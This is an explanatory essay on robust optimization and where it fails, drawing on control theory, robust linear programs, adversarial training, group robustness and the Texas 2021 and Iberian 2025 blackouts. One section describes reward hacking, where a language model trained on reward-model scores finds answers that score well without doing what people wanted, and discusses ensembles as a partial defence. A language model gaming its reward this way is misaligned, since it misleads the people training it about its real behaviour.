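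Forests with 16 to 1,024 owners were much less sensitive to the change in where lightning strikes than the forest with one owner. Those with fewer than 256 owners also performed close to the optimum under the original lightning in most settings. A single owner puts most firebreaks near the dangerous corner. Several owners each build firebreaks to keep out their neighbors' fires, including in places where lightning rarely strikes. These firebreaks also help when the lightning moves, although the owners don't build them for that purpose.

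The owners also leave some risks uncovered because each ignores the damage that a fire does to other plots. Large fires become more common as the number of owners grows. In the extreme case, where each owner has one site and planting is free, every site, or every site but one, has a tree, and a spark burns the whole forest. Moderate division works in this model because firebreaks protect the owner who makes them. Each of the supplier's 25 zones might likewise hold local reserves to protect itself, but it would not have the same reason to pay for a shared transmission line.

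### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Control engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. A controller measures a system, called the plant, and adjusts an input to keep the plant near a target. For a linear plant with random noise, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) method finds the controller that minimizes the average squared deviation from the target plus the squared control effort. This controller estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements and uses that estimate to adjust the input.

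An optimal controller that can measure the whole state exactly has a guaranteed stability margin. For example, the system remains stable even if the actuator, the device that carries out the controller's commands, has only about half its assumed strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

His proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let $m$ be the actual strength of the actuator divided by its assumed strength, $q$ the weight on deviations and $w$ the strength of the noise that enters the plant. With $a = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $b = 2+\sqrt{4+w}$, the system can be stable only if

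$$1 - \frac{a+b-4}{2ab} < m < 1 + \frac{1}{ab}.$$

An actuator 6% stronger than assumed makes the system unstable when $q = w = 1$, and an error of 0.01% is enough when $q = w = 10{,}000$. A designer might have expected the larger values to make the controller safer, because they put more weight on deviations and allow for more noise.

The LQG problem includes random noise but treats the actuator's strength as exactly known, so nothing in the optimization ensures a margin for error in that strength. The theorem doesn't imply that every LQG controller is fragile, and Doyle advised checking the margins of each design.

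He also suggested designing the estimator for fictitious noise, which sacrifices some optimality. In his example with $q = 1$, if the designer assumes extremely strong noise that enters only through the actuator, the system stays stable with an actuator anywhere from about half to more than 100 times its assumed strength. Like an uncertainty set wider than the data justify, the fictitious noise protects against an error missing from the model. It works because the designer knows which error to guard against and adds the noise in the right place.

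Results like this one helped motivate robust control, the design of one controller for a whole set of possible plants. *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) describes the common view that robust control arose in reaction to the shortcomings of optimal control, and adds that the distinction between the two has since effectively disappeared.

### Robust controllers that are fragile in a new way

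Robust control allows for errors in the model of the plant (the system being controlled) but usually assumes that the controller itself is exact. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) tested published controllers designed by several optimal and robust methods. In their examples, extremely small changes to the controller's coefficients made the system unstable. Real controllers have small errors in their coefficients because computers round numbers and electronic components vary.

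In one of the examples, the controller was designed to maximize how much stronger the plant's response could become before the system lost stability, and it allowed for an increase of 3.5 times. By Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, however, the controller could tolerate errors of only 0.000021% in its coefficients.

In a published comment, Mäkilä (1998) argued that Keel and Bhattacharyya's examples were textbook exercises whose objectives left out realistic design requirements. Mäkilä added that fragility "should not be a big problem" in applications if the objectives are sensible and the controller is implemented in a numerically sound way. Keel and Bhattacharyya replied that they disagreed on every point.

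*Fragility problem revisited* (Moreira and Basilio, 2007) also found a fault in the measurements. For a controller that suspends an object with an electromagnet, the original measure gave a tolerance of about $10^{-13}$ percent. The smallest change that destabilized the system was almost entirely an 80% change in one coefficient of about 1,468. This change looked tiny because the measure divided it by the combined size of all the coefficients, the largest of which was about $8 \times 10^{17}$. When Moreira and Basilio instead allowed every coefficient to vary by the same percentage, the tolerance was 6.58%.

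The same correction raised the tolerance in the first example to 0.0377%, nearly 1,800 times the original figure. That is still very small, so this controller was fragile. Moreira and Basilio attribute the fragility to the objective and the choice of weights, not to robust optimization itself. Other controllers can achieve almost the same objective value without being fragile, which suggests that the optimization sacrificed a useful margin for a tiny gain in the objective.

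The replies make a good case that engineers can avoid this fragility by adding the missing requirement to the design problem. An engineer can do that for rounding errors, but only once someone has pointed them out. So although the original numbers exaggerated the danger, the episode supports the view that robust methods move the difficulty to choosing what to include in the design problem.

### Bode's integral

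Better objectives removed the fragility in those examples, but some trade-offs in control are unavoidable. The engineer Hendrik Bode discovered the best-known one in the 1940s. Let $|S(i\omega)|$ be the effect of a disturbance of frequency $\omega$ with the controller running, divided by its effect without the controller. A value of 0.1 means that the controller removes 90% of the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. In its modern form, Bode's result is

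$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_k \text{Re}(p_k).$$

The sum covers the unstable modes of the plant and controller before the feedback loop is closed, and $\text{Re}(p_k)$ is the rate at which each grows. If there are no unstable modes, the integral is zero. Reducing disturbances at some frequencies makes the logarithm negative there, so it must be positive at others, where the controller amplifies them.

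Suppose a controller for a stable plant cuts disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second, or about one cycle every six seconds. This contributes $-\ln 10$, or about $-2.3$, to the integral. If the controller can spread the resulting amplification evenly over the next 10 radians per second, disturbances there grow by 26%. If it can use only the next 1 radian per second, they grow tenfold. An unstable mode with a growth rate of 1 per second adds $\pi$ to the total, which raises the amplification in the 10-radian case from 26% to 72%.

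The formula holds for a linear system that doesn't change over time, with one measurement and one control signal. The closed loop must be stable, and the combined response of plant and controller must fall off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. Under these conditions, every controller faces the trade-off. It can be harmless if the controller moves the amplification to frequencies where disturbances are rare. But a disturbance that does occur at one of those frequencies is amplified, which is the same kind of danger that sparks pose in the eastern half of the forest.

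Engineers can also change the conditions, for example by adding a second sensor that detects a disturbance before it reaches the plant. The controller can then act in advance, and the formula for a single feedback loop no longer limits the result.

### What carries over to real systems

The supplier faces a trade-off only when its budget is fixed, because money spent on spare capacity cannot also pay for a second line into zone 12. No law like Bode's applies to the spare capacity itself. Robust optimization can still increase exposure when it rearranges a plan instead of adding to it, as when Bertsimas and Sim's most protected portfolio put everything into one stock.

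Carlson and Doyle's later paper *Complexity and robustness* (2002) makes the stronger claim that specialized structure and robust-yet-fragile behavior are "inevitably intertwined" in complex systems. Their forest-fire model supports this claim when the optimizer has a limited resource and assumes a single distribution of hazards. The model does not show that real designers optimize this way, and Carlson and Doyle stress that it isn't meant to represent any specific system realistically.

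Data on the sizes of disasters do not show how common the mechanism is. *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, reports that one version of the theory agrees well with the sizes of wildfires and power outages. In two dimensions, this version predicts that the probability of an event larger than $s$ falls as $s^{-1/2}$. But the version that Newman and colleagues solved predicts $s^{-3/2}$, which does not fit real forest fires. Models with no design at all also produce distributions of this general form, so a good fit cannot show that optimization caused the large events.

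Individual failures are easier to interpret, but they may not illustrate a trade-off. Alderson and Doyle cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed on its first flight after its main flight computer crashed. The backup computer had crashed moments earlier because it ran the same software. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and wasn't needed in this phase of the flight. The backup protected the rocket against broken hardware but not against an error in the shared software, and it didn't make that error more likely.

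## Experiments: plans and trained models tested on disturbances they were not designed for

A single accident is weak evidence of how far a design's robustness extends beyond the disturbances its engineers considered. Experiments provide better evidence because researchers can build a plan for one set of disturbances and test it on another. Machine-learning researchers often do this, since running a trained model on new inputs takes little effort. Tests of robust plans more often use only disturbances from within the uncertainty set.

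### Linear programs with slightly wrong data

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 linear programs from the NETLIB collection. They treated as uncertain the coefficients that look like measurements or estimates, such as 8.598819. They treated simple fractions and all coefficients in equality constraints as exact. They computed each program's nominal plan, then randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%.

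In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal plan now violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that the violation exceeded 100% in six of those 13 and reached 210,000% in PILOT4.

A constraint in PILOT4 shows how tiny errors can cause large violations. Under the nominal plan, the left side of the constraint is an exact term of about 104,958 minus seven uncertain terms that add up to about 104,935. The difference must be at least 23.4, and the plan meets this requirement with no margin. If every uncertain coefficient is 0.1% larger than assumed, the subtracted terms grow by 105 and the left side falls to about −82, a violation of about 450% of the requirement. If the errors are instead random, with a maximum of 0.1%, the plan violates the constraint half the time, and by more than 150% in 18% of cases. The plan's reliance on large quantities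 canceling almost exactly is a worse problem than its lack of margin.

Robust plans that allowed for errors of 0.1% avoided these failures and worsened the objective by less than 1%. Their success follows from the theory, because the test errors were ten times smaller and lay well inside the uncertainty set. The experiment's new finding is that about one problem in seven badly needed the protection.

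Ben-Tal and colleagues found a similar result with a truss, a frame of thin bars designed to give way as little as possible under a load. A stray load 1% as large as the main one could make the nominal truss give way 17 times as much as the main load did. They then designed a robust truss for stray loads of up to 10% of the main load at any joint, and they, too, tested it only on loads it was designed for. Under the main load, it gave way only 0.2% more than the nominal truss. Under the worst of these loads, it was still almost as stiff, while the nominal truss gave way more than 3,000 times as much.

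### An antenna that withstood larger errors

The same researchers also tested antenna designs on errors outside the set the designs allowed for. The antenna has 40 rings, and the designer chooses how strongly to weight each ring's signal. The combined signal should be between 0.9 and 1 in the desired directions and as weak as possible in the others. Real devices never match the chosen weights exactly, so the researchers made two robust designs that allow for errors of 0.1%, one using a box as the set of possible errors and the other an ellipsoid. The table gives the strongest signal in the unwanted directions. Where there are errors, it gives the range over 100 random trials.

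| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |

Both robust designs withstood errors 20 times larger than those they allowed for. In the desired directions, the ellipsoid design missed its limits by at most 0.009, and the box design met them.

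The nominal antenna fails for the same reason as the PILOT4 plan. Errors of 0.1% can produce an unwanted signal of 536 only if the absolute values of the rings' contributions total more than 500,000 and the contributions almost completely cancel. A robust design needs a safety margin proportional to the size of those contributions, so it keeps them small. This limits the damage from errors of any size, including those outside the uncertainty set.

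This extra protection is not a guarantee. The signal depends linearly on the weights, so the worst combination of 2% errors would move it 20 times as far as the worst combination of 0.1% errors. The errors in the experiment were independent, and most canceled out. A single fault that pushed many weights in harmful directions at once could do much more damage.

The knapsack plans of Kurtz and van Parys, which came from uncertainty sets containing none of the actual data, also succeeded because they were less sensitive.

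### Scheduling power stations

Many power stations take hours to start and can change their output only gradually, so grid operators decide a day ahead which ones to run. This is the unit commitment problem. A two-stage robust model chooses the schedule first, then sets every station's output as if the operator knew demand for the whole day, but operators learn it hour by hour.

In *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2015), Lorca, Sun and colleagues built a model in which each decision uses only the information available at that hour. They tested it on a standard network with 118 connection points and on a real power system with 2,736. They report that it can significantly outperform both the nominal schedule and the two-stage robust schedule in operating cost and reliability.

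The comparison with the two-stage model is informative because both models are robust. Suppose demand might jump or collapse at noon. A station that changes output slowly has to start adjusting in the morning, before anyone knows which will happen. The two-stage model does not account for this difficulty, and a wider range for demand would not necessarily fix that. Lorca and colleagues fixed it by changing the model's structure. Their results still concern uncertain demand, which the model includes, and don't show how the schedule would perform under a fault that the model leaves out.

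### Plans based on a model with the wrong structure

*YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026) simulated a program to increase cancer screening through mailed test kits, text reminders and personal help for patients. The separate effect of each measure came from published trials. In the simulation, the effects overlapped, so each measure added less when combined with the others. A naive plan, which added up the separate effects, used all three measures at full strength. The robust plan used only one. Over 800 simulated cases, the average regret was 1.091 for the naive plan and 0.021 for the robust plan, in the simulation's own units of value.

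The naive plan's model omitted diminishing returns, but the robust method had assumed a 50% chance of them, so the result does not show that robustness protects against an unmodeled effect. A third plan, which also ignored the overlap but balanced several objectives, had a regret of only 0.407, so robustness does not account for most of the improvement over the naive plan. This was one small simulation by one researcher, who chose both the hidden effect and the alternatives the robust method considered.

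In another of Mishra's simulations, an early decision changed how well a later one worked. The robust planner did leave out this effect, because it made its decisions one stage at a time. Its regret grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the dependence. When the dependence was strong, the method rated its plan about 96% robust, although the plan had almost no chance of being the best one overall. A planner with the same robust objective that worked backward from the last stage had regret near zero.

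Mishra also used records of 41,188 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank to choose, for each group of customers, whether to call a mobile or a landline and how often. The robust rule scored each option by the average of the worst quarter of success rates that were plausible given the data. When training and test calls came from the same period, the success rate was 15.2% under the robust rule, 14.6% under a rule that used the best estimates, and 11.4% under the bank's existing practice.

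But the robust rule did worse than existing practice when Mishra trained it on earlier calls and tested it on later ones. It succeeded 21.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for existing practice. Success rates had roughly tripled between the two periods. The rule allowed for errors in estimating success rates from too few calls, but not for changes in the rates themselves.

### Adversarial training

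Image classifiers give researchers much better control over the test conditions. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss on labeled examples. Adversarial training instead solves

$$\min_\theta \ E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ a change to the image and $\theta$ the model's adjustable numbers. This is robust optimization with an uncertainty set of radius $\epsilon$ around each image. The set might limit the largest change to any one pixel, the sum of all the changes, or their Euclidean size. For a large network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers train against the worst change that a search finds. Unlike a robust linear program, the resulting model therefore has no guarantee even inside its set.

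*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests how such training carries over, using 1,440 combinations of network, training method and dataset. All the networks were pretrained on large image collections, then trained against small changes to individual pixels. The tests used unchanged images, the type of change used in training, and three other types: changes with a limited sum, changes with a limited Euclidean size, and everyday problems such as snow, blur and poor contrast.

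On two of the six datasets, the best networks classified more than 80% of images correctly under every type of change. The best overall configuration averaged 66% accuracy across all datasets and conditions. Networks that did well on one type of change tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of about 0.8. The correlation was 0.85 for the largest networks and 0.61 for the smallest.

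This is good evidence that robustness to listed disturbances and robustness to unlisted ones can occur together. It is weaker evidence that adversarial training causes robustness to unlisted disturbances, because every network in the comparison had some form of adversarial training. The correlation also includes scores on unchanged images, so it may partly reflect that some networks are better at recognizing images in every condition.

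Initial training on broad data may matter as much as a well-chosen uncertainty set. With enough computing power for the final training, the best network was one whose initial training used a very large labeled dataset and was not adversarial. The best network with adversarial initial training ranked ninth out of 80. When computing power was scarce, networks with adversarial initial training took the top three places. These networks had at most 90 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so the ranking may not hold at a larger scale.

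Results on natural image corruptions are also fairly good. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that under the most severe level of corruption, standard adversarial training gave 75.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and an improved method gave 77.8%. Neither method used these corruptions in training.

Deliberately chosen changes are harder to withstand. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested leading models on several types of change and reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between their average and worst-case robustness, though this figure comes from one independent researcher. According to Talluri, an earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench (2023), tested 16 models on nine types of change at 20 strengths and found that accuracy was below random guessing when each model faced the worst of them.

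According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), models trained for one size of change degrade substantially even at other sizes of the same change. The antenna was less affected by a change of scale, partly because its signal changes in proportion to the errors. A neural network's output need not change proportionally, and it can change abruptly just beyond the range the network was trained on. The paper's method gives the network the expected size of the change as an additional input. On CIFAR-10, this network was more accurate on average than separately trained ones, even when the expected size was wrong.

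### Listing more types of change

An obvious response is to train against several types at once. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) does this for the three mathematical types of pixel change described above, using several expert networks and choosing between them for each image. On ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, it classified 73.6% of unchanged images correctly, but only 39.7% of images stayed correctly classified under all three types. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset related to CIFAR-10, 18.2% stayed correctly classified under all three, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for two competing methods. Training included all three types, so the low accuracy cannot come from leaving one out, and protecting these networks against several types at once is itself difficult.

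Another approach is to clean the image before classifying it, which doesn't require a list of changes in the same way. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tested such a method on two types of change that it had not prepared for. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.1% and 73.6%, compared with 44.3% and 60.8% for an earlier cleaning method. These figures need some caution, because a weak search for harmful changes can make any defense look strong. Talluri recounts that earlier cleaning methods based on diffusion models, which remove noise step by step, appeared robust until researchers tested them properly.

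### Training on the worst-off group

Models can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose 95% of a hospital's patients belong to group A and 5% to group B. A diagnostic model that errs on 2% of group A and 40% of group B errs on 3.9% of patients overall. If group B grows to half of all patients, the overall error rate rises to 21%.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, protects against this change. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) formulates it, the method chooses a model $f$ to solve

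$$\min_f \ \max_{\lambda} \ \sum_g \lambda_g L_g(f), \qquad \lambda_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \lambda_g = 1,$$

where $L_g$ is the expected loss on group $g$ and $\lambda_g$ is that group's share of future cases. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so this amounts to minimizing the loss on the worst-off group. If a different model errs on 6% of group A and 10% of group B, its average error is at most 10% for any mix of the two. That promise does not extend to a third group, or to patients in group B who differ from those in the training data.

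The guarantee also depends on the true losses, but developers can measure losses only on their data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a model with low training loss on a minority group may still be inaccurate on new members of that group. A model can fit a few dozen examples closely without learning anything that applies to others.

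Training data often lacks group labels, so the developer has to infer groups that can stand in for the real ones. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested this on five tabular datasets. With inferred groups, its method averaged 72.6% accuracy on the worst-off group, compared with 73.7% with the true groups. Standard group DRO with the true groups reached 71.8%.

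In a separate test that moved the model to different target data, the method with inferred groups did worse, but its performance recovered when the researchers supplied the true groups. They suspect that the inferred groups did not match those in the test. A list of groups inferred from data can have gaps, just as a list written by people can.

Some of these experiments also use more knowledge than a developer would have. In the setup *ProME* (2026) describes, the training data have no group labels, but the validation data used to select the final model do, so someone must already know which groups matter. The setup also lets the groups' shares change while the cases within each group stay the same.

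*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a test on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs where the background can mislead the model. When the mix of species within the minority group changed, most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

On CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, one existing method did slightly better than the paper's own method on the original test. When the minority group changed, the existing method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7%, while the paper's method, which allows for changes within groups as well as between them, stayed accurate. Choosing a method by its score on the listed groups would therefore have favored the one that was less robust to this change.

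### Several learned reward models

Developers of language models often train them with a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score answers. Training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. Reward hacking occurs when it finds answers that score well without doing what people wanted. To make this harder, developers can train several reward models and maximize the lowest of their scores:

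$$\max_\pi \ E_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\min_{k} r_k(a)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the language model, $a$ an answer and $r_k(a)$ the score from reward model $k$. This is robust optimization over a short list of possible objectives. If what people want is some weighted average of the listed scores, an answer is at least as good as its lowest score. If all the reward models overrate the same kind of answer, there is no such guarantee.

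Suppose there are five reward models and each has a 10% probability of overrating a given bad answer. The probability that all five overrate it is 0.001% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they make the same errors. Even with independent errors, all five models would overrate about ten in a million bad answers, and a capable optimizer might find one.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, because the models share errors. Models that differed from the initial stage of training onward worked better together than models that differed only in the final stage, but even they could all reward the same undesirable features. Adding more reward models of the same kind is therefore a poor substitute for independent sources of judgment, much as a second flight computer running the same software did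 not protect Ariane 5.

### Why robustness sometimes carries over

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, give a theorem that helps explain these mixed results. Let $h(x)$ be the scores that a classifier gives to the possible labels of image $x$. For two types of change, let $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ be the sets of altered images they allow, and let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the model's expected losses under the worst change of each type, with $L_1 \ge L_2$. With high probability over a random sample of $n$ images,

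$$L_1 - L_2 \le \frac{M}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \Big( \max_{x' \in C_1(x_i)} \|h(x')-h(x_i)\| + \max_{x' \in C_2(x_i)} \|h(x')-h(x_i)\| \Big) + D.$$

Here $M$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ allows for sampling error. If neither type of change moves the scores much, the model must be about equally robust to both. The developer can measure and reduce how much a known type of change moves the scores. But the bound also depends on how much the new type moves them, which nobody can measure before encountering that type. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which robustness carries over, but doesn't guarantee that the condition holds.

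In practice, reducing the movement under known changes also helped with new ones. Dai and colleagues added a penalty for this movement and introduced new types of change one after another. The penalty improved accuracy by 5.48% when the model had to classify each image correctly under all three types of change: those of small Euclidean size, spatial distortions and changes of color. Even a penalty based on random noise, which takes less computation, helped with unfamiliar changes when it was applied during the initial training.

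The antenna fits this explanation because larger errors acted through the same large contributions that the robust design had already reduced. The supplier's reserve against high demand also helps when plants disconnect, because both events reduce the same total surplus. Robustness does not carry over to a disturbance that acts differently, such as the loss of the only line into zone 12.

Protecting a model against a new disturbance can also weaken its existing protection. When Dai and colleagues trained an already robust model further on a new type of change, it became less robust to the old one. The penalty on score movement reduced this loss, but the noise-based version was not enough, and the version based on worst-case changes was required.

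They propose a standard that allows for an incomplete list from the start. The model may have a higher loss for a limited time after a new type of change appears, but it must then recover without losing its earlier robustness. This is reasonable for a classifier whose first errors do little harm and whose developers can retrain it quickly. It suits the supplier less well, because building a second line into zone 12 takes far longer than customers there can go without power.

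## Power grids that met conditions beyond their planning scenarios

Grid operators have to decide in advance which conditions the power system must survive, and they write these conditions down as planning rules. The rules serve as an uncertainty set, although people usually choose them by judgment rather than calculation. After a blackout, we can compare what happened with the conditions the planners allowed for.

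### Planning rules as uncertainty sets

The simplest rule is a reserve margin, the percentage by which available capacity exceeds expected peak demand. The supplier's plan of 1,150 MW for a forecast of 1,000 MW has a margin of 15%. For the winter of 2020–21, the *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, listed 82,284 MW of capacity and an expected peak of 54,935 MW for Texas, a margin of about 50%. A reserve margin covers any combination of excess demand and lost capacity that totals no more than the margin, whatever the causes. But it is based only on totals, so it doesn't reflect where the capacity is or what might make many plants fail together.

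Planners also check the margin against extreme seasonal scenarios. Each scenario is one combination of demand, plant outages and weather, so the list is an uncertainty set with a few points.

For equipment failures, operators use the single-element rule, which engineers call N-1. A system of $N$ lines, transformers and generators must stay within its limits after losing any one of them. If $z_j = 1$ means that element $j$ has failed, the uncertainty set is

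$$Z = \Big\{z : z_j \in \{0,1\} \text{ for all } j, \ \sum_{j=1}^N z_j \le 1\Big\}.$$

This is a budget of uncertainty of one, applied to equipment instead of demand.

The rule would solve a problem that none of the supplier's demand sets could. If the only line into zone 12 is one of the elements the rule covers, the zone must keep its power when that line fails, whether the cause is a storm, a fire or a crane accident. The supplier therefore has to build a second line or a local generator.

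The rule protects poorly against the relay fault. Suppose the 200 MW comes from four plants of 50 MW each. The supplier has to withstand the loss of any one plant, but the relay disconnects all four. Planners could require the system to survive any two failures, but that would still not be enough, and it would add many more cases. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single failures and 499,500 possible pairs.

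### Texas in February 2021

ERCOT (2020), which operates the grid serving most of Texas, expected 82,513 MW of capacity for the winter of 2020–21 and a peak demand of 57,699 MW in normal weather. In the harshest of its four scenarios, demand reached 67,208 MW and 13,953 MW of thermal capacity, including gas, coal and nuclear plants, was unavailable, which left 1,352 MW to spare. ERCOT's manager of resource adequacy said that there was "sufficient generation to adequately serve our customers."

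In mid-February 2021, extreme cold and freezing rain covered Texas. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by the US regulators FERC and NERC, found that an average of 34,000 MW of ERCOT's generation was unavailable for more than two days in a row. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died.

S&P Global (2021) puts peak demand during the storm at 76,800 MW, about 9,600 MW above the harshest planning scenario. ERCOT had never supplied more than 69,871 MW in winter, so the S&P figure must include demand from customers who had no power.

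The table compares the storm with the harshest scenario for that winter and for the next two. Figures are in MW. The result for February 2021 is approximate because it combines average outages with peak demand.

| | Expected capacity | Demand | Capacity unavailable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harshest scenario, 2020–21 | 82,513 | 67,208 | 13,953 | 1,352 spare |
| February 2021 | 82,513 | 76,800 | 34,000 | about 28,300 short |
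| Harshest scenario, 2021–22 | 84,861 | 72,772 | 19,258 | 7,169 short |
| Harshest scenario, 2022–23 | 87,316 | 77,375 | 22,876 | 12,935 short |

### What the Texas scenarios left out

In 2021, demand and outages both exceeded the range ERCOT had assumed. ERCOT had based its extreme demand on the winter of 2011, adjusted for economic growth, but its extreme outages mainly on the three most recent winters. This left out the outages of February 2011, when a cold front disabled so many power plants that operators had to cut off customers. The harshest scenario therefore combined the demand of a severe winter with the plant failures of milder ones. Including the 2011 failures would have helped, but not enough, because the unplanned outages across Texas and the south-central states in 2021 were more than four times as large.

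The scenarios also ignored the dependence between demand, outages and wind output. ERCOT considered very low wind, which would remove another 5,279 MW, but only together with ordinary demand and outages. By ERCOT's own figures, adding low wind to the harshest scenario, a combination it had not listed, turns the 1,352 MW to spare into a shortage of 3,927 MW. Severe cold makes such combinations more likely because it raises demand for heating while freezing wind turbines, power plants and gas wells. FERC and NERC counted 1,045 generating units in the region that failed, lost output or could not start. If the units had failed independently, so many failures at once would have been practically impossible.

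Many power plants in Texas burn gas, and some of the facilities that produce and deliver the gas run on electricity. When operators cut off customers to keep the grid stable, they also cut off gas facilities that supplied power plants. ERCOT's scenarios included an allowance for fuel shortages, based partly on a cold day in January 2018, but had no variable linking the fuel supply to the power cuts.

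Suppose the supplier loses 1 MW of generation for every 10 MW of demand it disconnects. After the relay fault, the plan with 1,150 MW is 50 MW short, so the supplier has to disconnect about 56 MW to restore the balance. If it loses 5 MW of generation for every 10 MW disconnected, it has to disconnect 100 MW. Programs that pay customers to use less power in an emergency can cause the same problem if gas facilities enroll in them. A planner would count each MW saved as help, although saving it might also cut off a power plant's fuel.

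Adding capacity would have been an expensive remedy. If the additional plants had failed at the same rate as the existing ones, Texas would have needed about 131,000 MW of capacity to serve everyone, more than twice its normal winter peak. Insulating plants and gas wells addresses the cause directly, but an optimizer can choose insulation only if the model includes it as an option. Otherwise, it can only add more plants that are vulnerable to freezing.

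### How ERCOT revised its scenarios

For the next winter, ERCOT (2021) added a scenario with high demand, extreme plant outages and extremely low wind, a combination its earlier scenarios had lacked. But the highest demand it assumed was about 4,000 MW below the 2021 peak. It also excluded the outages of 15–28 February 2021 from its calculations because of the storm's "exceptional impact", and assumed that protecting plants and gas supplies from cold would prevent two thirds of the thermal outages beyond the typical level.

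As a result, the worst case had 10,713 MW of thermal outages, less than the 13,953 MW assumed before the storm. Better protection against cold was a good reason to expect fewer failures. According to Katy Times' *Texas grid vulnerable during severe winter weather even with new preparations*, a new rule required plants to fix "acute" problems from the February storm and make "best efforts" to ensure they could run through the winter. These requirements did not guarantee that outages would fall by as much as ERCOT assumed.

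ERCOT's worst case for the winter after the 2021 storm was below 2021 levels for both demand and unavailable capacity. A year later, ERCOT (2022) included the effects of a comparable storm but again reduced them to allow for better preparation. Demand in this worst case slightly exceeded the 2021 peak, but unavailable capacity was still about a third below the 2021 average.

Both revised worst cases ended in a shortage, even after ERCOT counted its emergency measures. A robust optimizer would have had to reject a plan that fell short in these cases, but ERCOT's assessment only reported the shortage and did not require anyone to add capacity. The Texas blackout is therefore better evidence about how people choose scenarios than about how well robust plans perform.

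### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, although the grid had passed its planning checks. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) summarizes the panel's first report, which found that regional planners had detected no violation of the single-element rule and no conflicts between planned outages, and had confirmed enough generating capacity to meet demand.

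The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current system without delivering energy. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, as can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high.

Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant set to absorb 20 units for every 100 MW absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50 MW, even if the voltage is rising, and none if it disconnects.

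According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), power and voltage began to oscillate around noon. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. This left lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within its permitted range. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors when the oscillations made the voltage dip. At 12:32 only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand.

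At 12:32:57 overvoltage disconnected a transformer in Granada, removing 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants supplying 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that, plants supplying 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) explains that each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage at neighboring plants. The last link still carrying power to France stopped at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first disconnection.

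Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on its 400 kV network, while Portugal allowed 420 kV. The panel found that Spain's limit was too close to the voltage at which plants disconnect, so an operator could obey the limit and still have little margin before a cascade. Some plants disconnected below the limit. Gouverneur (2025) reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that the Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its transmission side was only 417.9 kV. The panel also found that many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the system's needs.

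### Why spare capacity did not help

A power plant that is switched off absorbs no reactive power, so idle capacity could not have held the voltage down. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that even doubling the links to other countries would not have stopped the blackout, as The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* reports.

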